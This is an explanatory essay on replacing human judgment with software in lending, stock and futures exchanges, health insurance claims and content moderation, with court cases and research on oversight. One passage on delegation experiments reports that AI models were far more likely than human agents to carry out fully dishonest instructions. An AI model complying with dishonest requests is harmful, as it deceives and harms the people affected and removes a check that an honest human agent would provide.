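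On average, the officers' changes to the AI's recommendations lowered profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52 percent of cases. That average covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses officers avoided by rejecting applicants. Officers did better when they recorded soft information, such as whether the applicant's family would help with repayments. They did worse when they knew the applicant, had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were deciding late on a Friday, when weekly targets were due. Complicated applications and tiredness explained more of the variation in their results than either soft information or conflicts of interest.

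In July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when evaluating its officers. Most signs of conflicting interests then weakened, but complicated cases and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. In health insurance, critics have the opposite worry, that targets push reviewers to agree with the software.

In an interview published as ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, described findings from a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators saw the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. Those evaluators disagreed with the algorithm about as often as the others, but their overrides were more often right, and they were better at noticing when the reasons contradicted each other. The reviews reduced wrongful rejections without adding many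 bad loans, but evaluators who overrode the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

Many banks assume that trusting the algorithm is safest, according to ASU News. Lu recommends that banks decide who may override the algorithm and when, and regularly check how overrides affect wrongful rejections and defaults. American law gives refused applicants a right to the reasons but not to a human reviewer, while European law gives some applicants a right to human review.

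### Whether a rule protects the borrower

Removing discretion may protect applicants from a prejudiced officer. Khoei cites a 2024 study by Howell and colleagues as evidence that automated underwriting reduces discrimination, and Jansen and colleagues cite two other studies that found the same for lending algorithms. Companies that sell these systems have long made a similar argument. While the US housing department was investigating whether the Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae programs hurt minority homebuyers, the Freddie Mac Foundation sponsored a report claiming that Loan Prospector got more minority buyers into homes than manual underwriting did. The foundation had an obvious interest in that result, which the trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance covered.

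A lending program can still discriminate, even if it does so less than loan officers. Lu points out that models trained on past decisions can repeat any imbalance in them. Wrongful refusals are especially hard to correct because a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People with short credit histories may also lose the chance to explain their circumstances to someone who can take them into account.

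A strict rule can also protect borrowers from officers who are selling to them. When the officer lowered the customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, the customer got a loan that the bank's own standards should have ruled out. If the officer had been unable to change the figure, the bank would have been safer, and perhaps the customer too. But the bank writes the rule, so the rule doesn't protect borrowers from the bank. The car-loan program prevented some defaults but also charged higher interest.

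More accurate predictions and distrust of loan officers explain the automation of lending better than a wish to cut wages or weaken workers does. The software predicted defaults on complicated loans better than underwriters did, and officers paid by volume abused their discretion. The resale of loans explains why even lenders with good underwriters adopted the same few programs. But these studies mostly measure results and contain little about what managers said when they chose the software. A bank that worried only about its officers' judgment could have stopped paying them by volume. Automated screening may have appealed to banks partly because it let them keep paying officers to sell while limiting the damage.

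## Stock and futures exchanges: closing the trading floor

For a long time, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (the Merc) couldn't take decisions away from the traders on their floors without asking them, because the traders were members who owned the exchange and helped to govern it. Traders at the Merc voted on the system that might replace them. By contrast, a bank can take lending decisions away from its officers without asking them, and General Electric's managers chose the machine tools for their machinists.

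### Matching orders by hand and by program

The NYSE assigned each stock to one specialist, who stood at a post on the floor. Brokers walked over with customers' orders, and smaller orders arrived on his screen. *Blended Automation* (2015), which draws on Beunza and Millo's observations of the exchange between 2003 and 2012, describes his two roles. As an agent he matched customers' orders, often by collecting them for a short time and then setting one price for all of them. As a dealer he traded with his own firm's money when there were too few buyers or sellers. If brokers wanted to sell 1,000 shares at about $20 and others wanted to buy only 700, the specialist would pair off 700 and might buy the remaining 300 himself to keep the price from dropping sharply.

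The specialist decided when to pause trading, how much of his firm's money to risk and how much to tell each broker. Beunza and Millo watched a broker arrive with a large buy order. The specialist hinted that many other buyers were waiting, so the broker could come back later. Such hints help investors with large orders, who would move the price against themselves if they announced their plans. But a specialist who knows what customers are about to do can also trade ahead of them.

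An electronic order book is a list of offers to buy and sell. A program called a matching engine pairs each new order with the best price on the list and, in most systems, fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrived. If Ann offers 200 shares at $20.01 and Ben offers 300 at the same price a second later, a customer who orders 300 gets all of Ann's and 100 of Ben's. Nobody can favour a friend or hold the order back until more sellers turn up.

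The Merc traded futures, which are contracts to buy something at a set price on a later date. Its members stood in stepped pits and made deals by shouting and hand signals. A broker with a customer's order could choose which of the surrounding traders to deal with.

### How the Merc's members gave up their pits

In *Mechanizing the Merc*, MacKenzie (2015) tells the Chicago story mainly from interviews because the exchanges have no public archives on the subject. Leo Melamed, a longtime leader of the Merc, once believed that futures trading needed pits. He changed his mind in 1986 while watching runners carry paper orders across the floor and drop some of them. He also worried about London, whose futures exchange opened before the East Asian business day ended, while Chicago's pits were closed.

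In October 1987 the members approved an electronic system, later named Globex, on the condition that it would never trade the pits' products while the pits were open. It started in 1992, ran only at night and attracted little business. Reuters, the news and data company, had spent about $100 million building it.

Brokers had the most to lose, since customers paid them to carry orders into the pit. Many traders also objected, because they were skilled at reading faces and noise, which a screen didn't convey. James Oliff, who supported the change, told MacKenzie that people had spat in his face.

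Melamed also objected to "broker groups", whose members pooled their fees. Other traders suspected them of steering profitable customer orders to one another. This was an agency problem like the one in bank lending, but these agents also had votes at the exchange. When Melamed campaigned in 1996 to limit how much the members of a group could trade among themselves, he received death threats.

The design of Globex is good evidence that distrust of insiders mattered. The rival Chicago Board of Trade planned a system called Aurora that would have shown each trader as an icon in a simulated pit and let users choose whom to trade with. The Merc's Globex hid everyone's identity and filled orders on a first-come, first-served basis. Don Serpico, who ran the Merc's information systems, recalled that the Board "wanted to pick their brother-in-law". But he was speaking more than twenty years later,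 and technical limits also discouraged the Merc from simulating a pit. The Board gave up Aurora because the data networks of the time couldn't carry it, so the two designs never competed.

Competition between exchanges did more than these arguments to move trading onto screens. In 1997 the Board of Trade was about to win the right to sell futures on the Dow Jones share index. Melamed's allies responded with the E-Mini, a small version of the Merc's share-index contract that traded electronically during the day. The Merc's lawyer agreed that it was a new product and so didn't break the promise of 1987. Five E-Minis equalled one pit contract, so traders at terminals beside the pit could buy whichever was cheaper and sell the other, which kept the electronic market busy.

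Soon afterwards an all-electronic German exchange took nearly all the trading in German government bond futures from London's pits within a few months. In January 1999 the Merc's members voted to let all its contracts trade on Globex during the day. Even then, the pit for Eurodollar futures, which are bets on interest rates, carried on much as before. On some days 2,000 people crowded into it.

The Merc changed from a membership organization to a corporation in November 2000. In 2004 the London exchange announced an electronic contract to compete with the Eurodollar pit, and the Merc's leaders threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of its trading moved to Globex. They still had to win over a majority in huge, angry meetings, but once trading began to move, it moved faster than they had expected.

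Rivalry explains the timing better than the change in ownership does, because members had voted for daytime electronic trading while they still controlled the exchange. But a corporation can issue an ultimatum more easily than a club whose members can vote down its leaders. Members who held shares in the new company could also profit from Globex even if they lost their place in the pit.

### The specialists' scandal

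In New York, regulators had better evidence of abuse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, found that specialists at all seven of the exchange's specialist firms had traded improperly between 1999 and 2003. One method was "interpositioning". When one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares and another wants to buy them, the specialist should match the two orders, say at $20.02. A specialist who interpositions buys from the first customer at $20.00, sells to the second at $20.04 and keeps the $40 difference. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), these practices cost customers more than $158 million. Five of the firms agreed to pay $241.8 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC 2004).

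The exchange was responsible for policing its own members and did it badly. Its software flagged a specialist for trading ahead of a customer only if the customer's order had been on the screen for 90 seconds, or 60 in later years. Analysts generally checked each firm's alerts for one randomly chosen day a month. The software produced nearly 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002, and the analysts referred about 200 for investigation.

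The exchange pointed out that the illegal profits came to $155 million over five years in which it handled $50 trillion of trades, according to Deseret News' *15 NYSE specialists charged*. That is about 3 cents on every $10,000. This average doesn't show that the worst abuses were concentrated in a few stocks, but it suggests that stopping them would have saved most investors very little. Specialists told Beunza and Millo that they froze the screen, a practice regulators held against them, to try to finish an auction while prices kept moving. In 2006 a judge reversed the convictions of several leading specialists.

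### The Hybrid Market

The scandal and the resignation of the exchange's chairman in 2003 over a $190 million pay package weakened the floor politically. John Thain, who became chief executive in 2004, bought out the members' seats and acquired an electronic exchange. Traders on the floor booed him in March 2006. After a merger with the European exchange Euronext, the floor brought in only about a tenth of revenue.

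In 2005 the SEC adopted a rule requiring exchanges to respond to orders within a second, while a specialist's auction could take 30 seconds. The SEC's chief economist, Lawrence Harris, had opposed an exemption for the NYSE because he thought it would give specialists an unfair advantage. Beunza and Millo conclude that the exchange automated because the law required it to. But the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006) shows that the exchange filed its first plan in February 2004, the year before the rule. The exchange may have expected the rule or feared losing business to faster rivals.

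Before the Hybrid Market, only about 11 percent of the exchange's volume traded automatically, in orders of up to 1,099 shares. The new system removed that limit and let specialists use their own algorithms. If a price moved too far too fast, trading went back to a manual auction.

*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) compared trading before and after the change, which came at the end of 2006. The time to complete an order at the market price fell from 10 seconds to less than one. Prices became more accurate, meaning they contained less random noise. But the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best price for a buyer and the best price for a seller) widened, which immediately made trading more expensive.

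Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider spread to adverse selection, the risk of trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $20.02 and good news makes them worth $20.10. On the old floor he might have had time to withdraw the offer. In a fast market someone buys the shares before he can, so he loses 8 cents a share and sets a wider spread next time. These quick purchases also make the price reflect the news sooner, which is why price accuracy and trading costs could rise together.

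The exchange's own account was more favorable, but similar in part. Investment Executive quoted an exchange official as saying that displayed spreads had narrowed substantially, while effective spreads, which reflect actual trade prices, had widened slightly.

An earlier piece of automation had a clearer benefit. Until 2003, specialists updated the best available prices by hand. Hendershott's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* found that spreads on large companies' shares narrowed when software took over this task. The task required no judgment because the prices were already in the order book, whereas a specialist running an auction had to decide when to wait.

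The Hybrid Market nearly eliminated the specialists, whose auctions couldn't keep up with the continuous flow of electronic orders. The system was still too slow to hold off competitors, taking 360 milliseconds to process an order when rivals needed about 10. The exchange's market share fell from 83 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2009.

In November 2008 the exchange, under a new chief executive, changed the specialists' job. It gave them better algorithms and subsidies but took away their advance look at customers' orders, which had made abuse easy. They now ran manual auctions only at the opening and close and in unusual conditions, when their judgment seemed most useful. The exchange would hardly have subsidized the specialists if it had simply wanted to get rid of untrustworthy insiders.

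During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. Exchanges without floors had to cancel more than 15,000 trades made at absurd prices. The NYSE cancelled none, which Beunza and Millo credit to its floor. But when the NYSE slowed trading in a stock, sellers could go to other exchanges, so some of its good record may have come from making conditions worse on those exchanges.

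### What happened when the floor closed in 2020

The pandemic provided a better test when the NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 and continued trading electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the affected stocks with the change in a control group over the same period. The comparison cancels out any increase in volatility that panic about the virus caused equally in both groups.

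Spreads and pricing errors rose in the affected stocks relative to the others. According to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works, pricing errors increased by 2 to 6 percent. This is a small effect, since a typical error of 10 cents would grow to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents.

The effect of closing the floor in March 2020 was hard to isolate because the pandemic hit some kinds of company much harder than others. Brogaard and colleagues therefore also examined two later, partial reopenings of the floor. The results suggested that in-person conversation was a source of useful information. Roesch gave the university a second explanation, that clients can give a floor broker some discretion in carrying out an order.

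*Vestigial Tails?* (2021) studied the same closure and was much less favourable to floor brokers. It looked only at the auction that sets each day's closing price. The NYSE, unlike Nasdaq, let floor brokers submit orders late in this auction. Price changes in the NYSE's auction were more likely to reverse afterwards, which suggests that late orders had pushed the price to the wrong level.

Both findings can be right, since brokers may improve prices by talking to each other and still distort the close by using a privilege that the exchange's rules gave them. That privilege has little to do with human judgment, since the exchange could give it to anyone with a computer. Customers didn't seem to miss the floor much. The Lincoln Daily News report *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* noted that the closure caused no significant drop in the NYSE's market share.

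### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Once programs trade with each other, a person who is supposed to step in may have very little time to do so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

Knight had stopped using an old trading function in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that counted completed shares, so the old function would no longer stop once it had filled an order. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they activated the old function.

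Knight's system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It lost about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw huge positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no alerts and didn't display the firm's limits. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't linked to the firm's outgoing orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault before trading began, and nobody acted on them. Then the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

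These employees were on the loop, but they had neither the information to understand the fault nor clear instructions about when to disconnect the system. Even five minutes of thought would have cost about $50 million. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode, and it faulted Knight for having no automatic control to stop orders at a set limit. At this speed, people can do more by checking software and setting limits beforehand than by watching the trades.

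Knight mostly lost its own money, so it had good reason to want better safeguards. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system, but it fixed only that fault. The SEC (2013) later fined it $12 million, far less than the trading loss.

### Who gained from automation

An order book lets far fewer people handle far more trades, which is an efficiency gain even after allowing for occasional disasters. Distrust of insiders influenced the design of Globex and the SEC's refusal to exempt the NYSE, but it wasn't enough to close the floors. In 1989, after an undercover FBI investigation, prosecutors charged 45 Chicago traders and a clerk, yet the pits lasted another fifteen years. They emptied when members saw that their customers might leave for another exchange.

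Some of the customers' savings were only a transfer from brokers, who lost the fees they had charged for carrying orders into the pit. Part of those fees may have been a worker rent, although the brokers were part-owners of the exchange and had a say in the decision to close the floor.

New intermediaries, the high-frequency trading firms, also took over some of the old ones' profits. They use algorithms to make tiny profits on enormous numbers of trades. An options trader and a Merc broker founded one such firm, Getco, in 1999. At times it accounted for a fifth of all trading in some leading American shares. Unlike the specialists, these firms had no duty to keep prices steady.

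Trading firms compete largely on speed. MacKenzie describes a cable that its builders began laying in 2009, at first secretly, straight through the Allegheny Mountains to shorten the data route between Chicago and New Jersey. A firm whose data arrives a millisecond earlier takes a profit that a competitor would have made. The price also becomes accurate a millisecond sooner, but that is of almost no use to someone saving for retirement. Each firm has good reason to pay for the cable, but mostly to gain a larger share of the same profits.

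## Health insurance claims: reviewers who follow the software

At Knight Capital, the staff had minutes to stop a program that was already trading. Health insurers usually have hours or days to decide on a claim, and when an American insurer refuses one for medical reasons, a doctor normally signs the refusal. Journalists and patients have accused two of the largest insurers, UnitedHealth and Cigna, of letting software decide and having doctors sign, but both companies deny it.

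The UnitedHealth dispute concerns Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. More than 30 million people have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member. The insurer must cover the same basic care as traditional Medicare, but it makes more money when members use less of it. Some of the largest savings come from care after a hospital stay. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 in 2022 on an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907.

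### From a prediction to a refusal

UnitedHealth reviews these stays through naviHealth, a company that one of its subsidiaries bought in 2020. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimates what care a new patient will need and for how long by searching millions of medical records for patients with similar diagnoses, ages and other conditions, according to KFF Health News's *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*.

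UnitedHealth described the next steps in a 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for the home. The estimate also helps the coordinator choose a date for checking whether the patient still needs the nursing home. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors, who are doctors, can refuse more days. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in all. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

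Even if the doctors never look at the software's estimate, it can change the outcome by affecting when and how often someone reviews whether a stay should end. For example, if each review had a 10 percent chance of wrongly ending a stay, a patient who had three reviews would face a 27 percent risk (1 − 0.9³), even if the doctors were equally careful each time. Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, so the software can't be the cause of every review.

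The health news outlet STAT reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, in an article excerpted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, which was Security Health Plan and not UnitedHealth, stopped paying. A single match between an estimate and a refusal could be a coincidence, so naviHealth's instructions to its staff about using the estimates matter more.

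### The 1 percent target

STAT reported in 2023 that coordinators had little freedom to depart from nH Predict. In a summary of *Denied by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards, its reporters wrote that the company aimed to keep stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected, or about four hours for a 17-day estimate. The margin had earlier been 3 percent. Employees had to follow the projections almost exactly or risk losing their jobs.

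The target covered patients overall, so individual stays could vary. If two patients are each predicted to stay 17 days, and one stays 13 and the other 21, their average matches the prediction exactly. But a coordinator whose patients mostly stay longer than predicted can meet the target only by sending others home early. *Outrage of the Month*, a column by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the target applied even when Medicare's rules justified more days.

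UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. Their account of the doctors' role could be accurate even if STAT is right about the coordinators. Medical directors might judge each case independently but see only the cases that coordinators refer, and coordinators with a target to meet may refer more cases. It would help to know how often medical directors approve more days after a referral. If they almost never do, their review is probably a formality.

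If STAT's account is correct, the coordinators had much of what meaningful oversight requires. They had medical training, knew the patients and could approve more days without asking anyone, but they weren't protected from punishment for doing so.

### Denial rates and the Senate investigation

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff, under the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They focused on prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall refusal rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, but the rate rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent for care after a hospital stay and from 1.4 to 12.6 percent for admission to skilled nursing facilities.

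Medicare's criteria did not become stricter in those years, and the government relaxed some of them during the pandemic. But these figures count refused admissions, whereas the 1 percent target was about the length of stays. nH Predict's role in admissions is also disputed. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using it in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In its court filing, UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that they used it for some part of that process before then.

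It is also unclear when naviHealth took over. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began providing some services for its Medicare plans in July 2019. Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care, after UnitedHealthcare announced the move in March 2021. Both can be right if naviHealth took over gradually, but the steepest rise in refusals fits the later date better.

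The Senate staff found more direct evidence about another program, a model that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021. It sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes of an internal meeting recorded "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more refusals. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. The reviewers may have become more accurate, or more willing to refuse once the software had flagged a case. UnitedHealthcare could have found out which by having the extra refusals checked independently.

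The clearest evidence of motive comes from CVS. In a 2019 presentation, the company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million the previous year by refusing requests for inpatient facilities. By March 2022 it had put off a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, which would have reduced paperwork, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". This shows that CVS valued prior authorization more for the refusals than for saving reviewers' time, though it doesn't prove that the refused care was necessary.

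### The class action against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that the judge let continue depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

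The case is therefore about whether people decided the claims, so the court doesn't have to rule on whether each patient needed more care. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members paid too much for policies that lacked the promised review. If the court accepts this argument, it may have to decide how much a doctor must do before a decision counts as the doctor's own.

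In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid coordinators. UnitedHealth had argued that its reasons for the purchase were irrelevant to a contract claim. The *Order* (2026) did not require the company to disclose the source code, and it left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

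At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add the defence that patients can't claim damages over premiums regulators have approved. It also told the two sides to propose new deadlines. Under the earlier timetable in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients had until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case would be ready for trial in December 2027. The court had not yet ruled on the central allegation.

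### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's PxDx system checks claims after the patient has had a test or treatment. It compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a diagnosis on Cigna's list of accepted reasons, the claim can go through. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system puts the claim in a batch with other mismatches for a Cigna doctor to refuse.

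ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals without opening the patients' files. They refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. ProPublica found that one doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a single month. At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 refusals would take 20 hours and 300,000 would take 100 hours.

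A doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the signature added almost nothing to the decision, even though some state laws require a physician to make it. But 1.2 seconds doesn't include the time doctors spent drawing up the list. If the list is sound, checking every file is wasteful, and Cigna made a real efficiency gain by skipping it. At five minutes each, 300,000 files would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. If the list often misses good reasons for a test, a doctor who read the file could correct the mistake, and Cigna has left patients to pay for its mistakes.

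Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" in court. It has said publicly that it uses PxDx only for certain low-cost procedures, and that nobody loses treatment, since the review happens afterwards, but the patient may still get the bill. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", although a simple rule can replace a doctor's judgment as completely as a complicated model can.

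Patients who sued Cigna in California in 2023 allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors use PxDx to refuse thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. The court has dismissed part of the case, including every claim to recover unpaid benefits. In a *Minute Order* (2026), it gave the patients until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent a larger group and scheduled written arguments into February 2027. Both sides requested more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that August. The reported speed of the reviews is much better evidence that oversight is nominal than anything public about naviHealth, but no court has decided whether Cigna broke the law.

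### Experiments on delegation and blame

Both companies say that their doctors make the decisions, so the software isn't blamed in these cases. If a refusal is wrong, the doctor who signed it appears to be at fault, rather than the managers who chose the software and set the targets, because the managers didn't refuse the care themselves. Three sets of experiments suggest why this arrangement might appeal to managers.

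John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger over several rounds. Some decided for themselves how much to give. Others hired an agent to decide, and could switch agents between rounds. Agents earned more when more people hired them. The strangers received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases almost nothing. Agents acted selfishly without being ordered to, because generous agents lost customers. naviHealth also competes for customers, since it reviews care for several insurers.

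In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found that avoiding blame was a strong reason to delegate a decision. Each group in their experiment had two players who could decide and two who could only receive. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair one gave the first two players 9 points each and the receivers 1 each. The first player could choose a split or leave the choice to the second. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the other players. When the second player chose the unfair split, receivers punished mainly that player, although the first had handed over the decision. More than half of the first players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with fewer than one in five when it wasn't.

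Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan, Raluca Rilla and colleagues tested delegation to machines in thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 percent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a program to follow. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 percent asked for honest reports.

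Participants cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out what the machine should do. Similarly, a manager who sets a target for average length of stay never has to say which patient should leave early. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the AI models were far more likely than human agents to obey a fully dishonest instruction. Replacing employees with software therefore also removes people who might refuse.

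These results don't show what managers at UnitedHealth or Cigna intended. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, and the right answer in the die-roll task was obvious, whereas people often disagree honestly about when a nursing-home stay should end. Firms also answer to regulators and courts, and may face other liabilities, such as claims over the trauma that content reviewers suffer. A company usually remains legally responsible for decisions it hands to an employee or contractor, and in both lawsuits the patients sued the insurers. But a large company has more layers of delegation than a laboratory game, and much more money at stake. The experiments make responsibility shifting a plausible motive, but only internal documents or testimony could establish it in a particular firm.

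### Needless care and uneven decisions

Insurers have a reasonable argument for reviewing care against a common standard. Nursing homes earn more when patients stay longer, so they too have a conflict of interest when they advise on care. The Institute of Medicine found in *Variation in Health Care Spending* (2013) that differences in care after a hospital stay accounted for 73 percent of the regional variation in Medicare spending. Differences that large are unlikely to come only from how ill patients are. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans could control costs, and that regulators expect them to cut unnecessary care.

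The Senate subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving hospital than people in traditional Medicare but had equal or better outcomes, such as fewer returns to hospital. If a patient recovers as well at home, the nearly $13,000 difference between the two kinds of care is mostly a real saving, though part of it becomes a cost to the family if her daughter has to leave work for three weeks to look after her. Most of the studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose, so they don't show that the additional refusals were harmless.

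Using an average as a limit also ends care too early for patients who need longer than average. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days in a nursing home. Their average is 17 days, which is a good prediction for the group. Ending every stay at 17 days saves nothing on the first three patients and sends the other two home 3 and 11 days early. If the insurer then adds these shortened stays to its data, the average falls to 14.2 days, and the next group has to leave even sooner. Medicare's test is whether a patient still needs daily skilled care, which an average can't determine.

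Common software hasn't made decisions consistent between insurers either. In *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal's office cites a report by the federal health department's inspector general on inpatient rehabilitation, a more intensive kind of care. Humana refused 72 percent of admission requests, while sixteen smaller insurers refused an average of 41 percent. The insurers have different members, but all of them must cover the care that traditional Medicare covers.

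### What successful appeals can show

Patients can appeal a refusal, first to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. In 2022 Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.4 million of more than 46 million requests. Patients appealed fewer than one in ten of those refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the decisions they reconsidered. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has "a 90% error rate", as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. They base this figure on successful appeals.

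A high reversal rate shows that many of the patients who appealed should have been approved the first time. It doesn't show how often the insurer is wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The inspector general's staff produced a better estimate by examining a sample of refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved.

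An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 130 of them wrongly. Eighty of the wrongly refused patients appeal and win, while 15 of the other 870 appeal and lose. About 84 percent of the appeals succeed, although only 13 percent of the refusals were wrong.

Patients may also never appeal some of the worst mistakes. A patient with dementia and no family nearby may have an excellent case but nobody to make it. Others can't risk having to pay for the nursing home while they wait. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was careless, because the nursing home may have sent the crucial records only after the refusal.

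UnitedHealthcare staff discussed this problem in December 2022. They wanted to gather better medical information at the start, which could prevent wrong refusals for everyone, and considered using machine learning to identify the cases most likely to be appealed. If an insurer took extra care only with those cases, its reversal rate would fall while patients who never appeal were still wrongly refused. An outside doctor who checks a random sample of refusals would still find these wrong refusals.

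## Facebook and YouTube: replacing content reviewers, 2016 to 2026

Facebook wrongly took action against at least 36.5 million posts and other items in three months of 2025, according to company figures in Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers decided about 46 million requests for care in all of 2022. No company could pay people to review everything at Facebook's scale, so Facebook and YouTube leave most posts to software and have reviewers judge the doubtful ones. Since 2016, both have also removed people from some of the doubtful decisions, for different reasons.

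### How a post reaches a reviewer

Software estimates how likely each new post is to break a rule, such as a ban on threats. Managers set thresholds for acting on these estimates. In a simple version, the software removes posts above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Users can also report posts, and YouTube has people checking those reports around the clock.

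Suppose the software gives 100 posts a 95 percent chance of breaking a rule and another 100 a 60 percent chance. Automatically removing the first group takes down about 5 harmless posts. Reviewers can check the second group one by one. Without reviewers, the company has to remove the whole second group, including about 40 harmless posts, or leave up about 60 harmful ones.

Facebook's software ranks posts for human review by how serious the likely violation is and how far the post may spread (Fortune, 2020). A cruel post about one teenager, visible only to her classmates, could therefore wait behind a milder one that is spreading fast. More recently, the company has used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to remove posts from the review queue when the company is sure they are harmless, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

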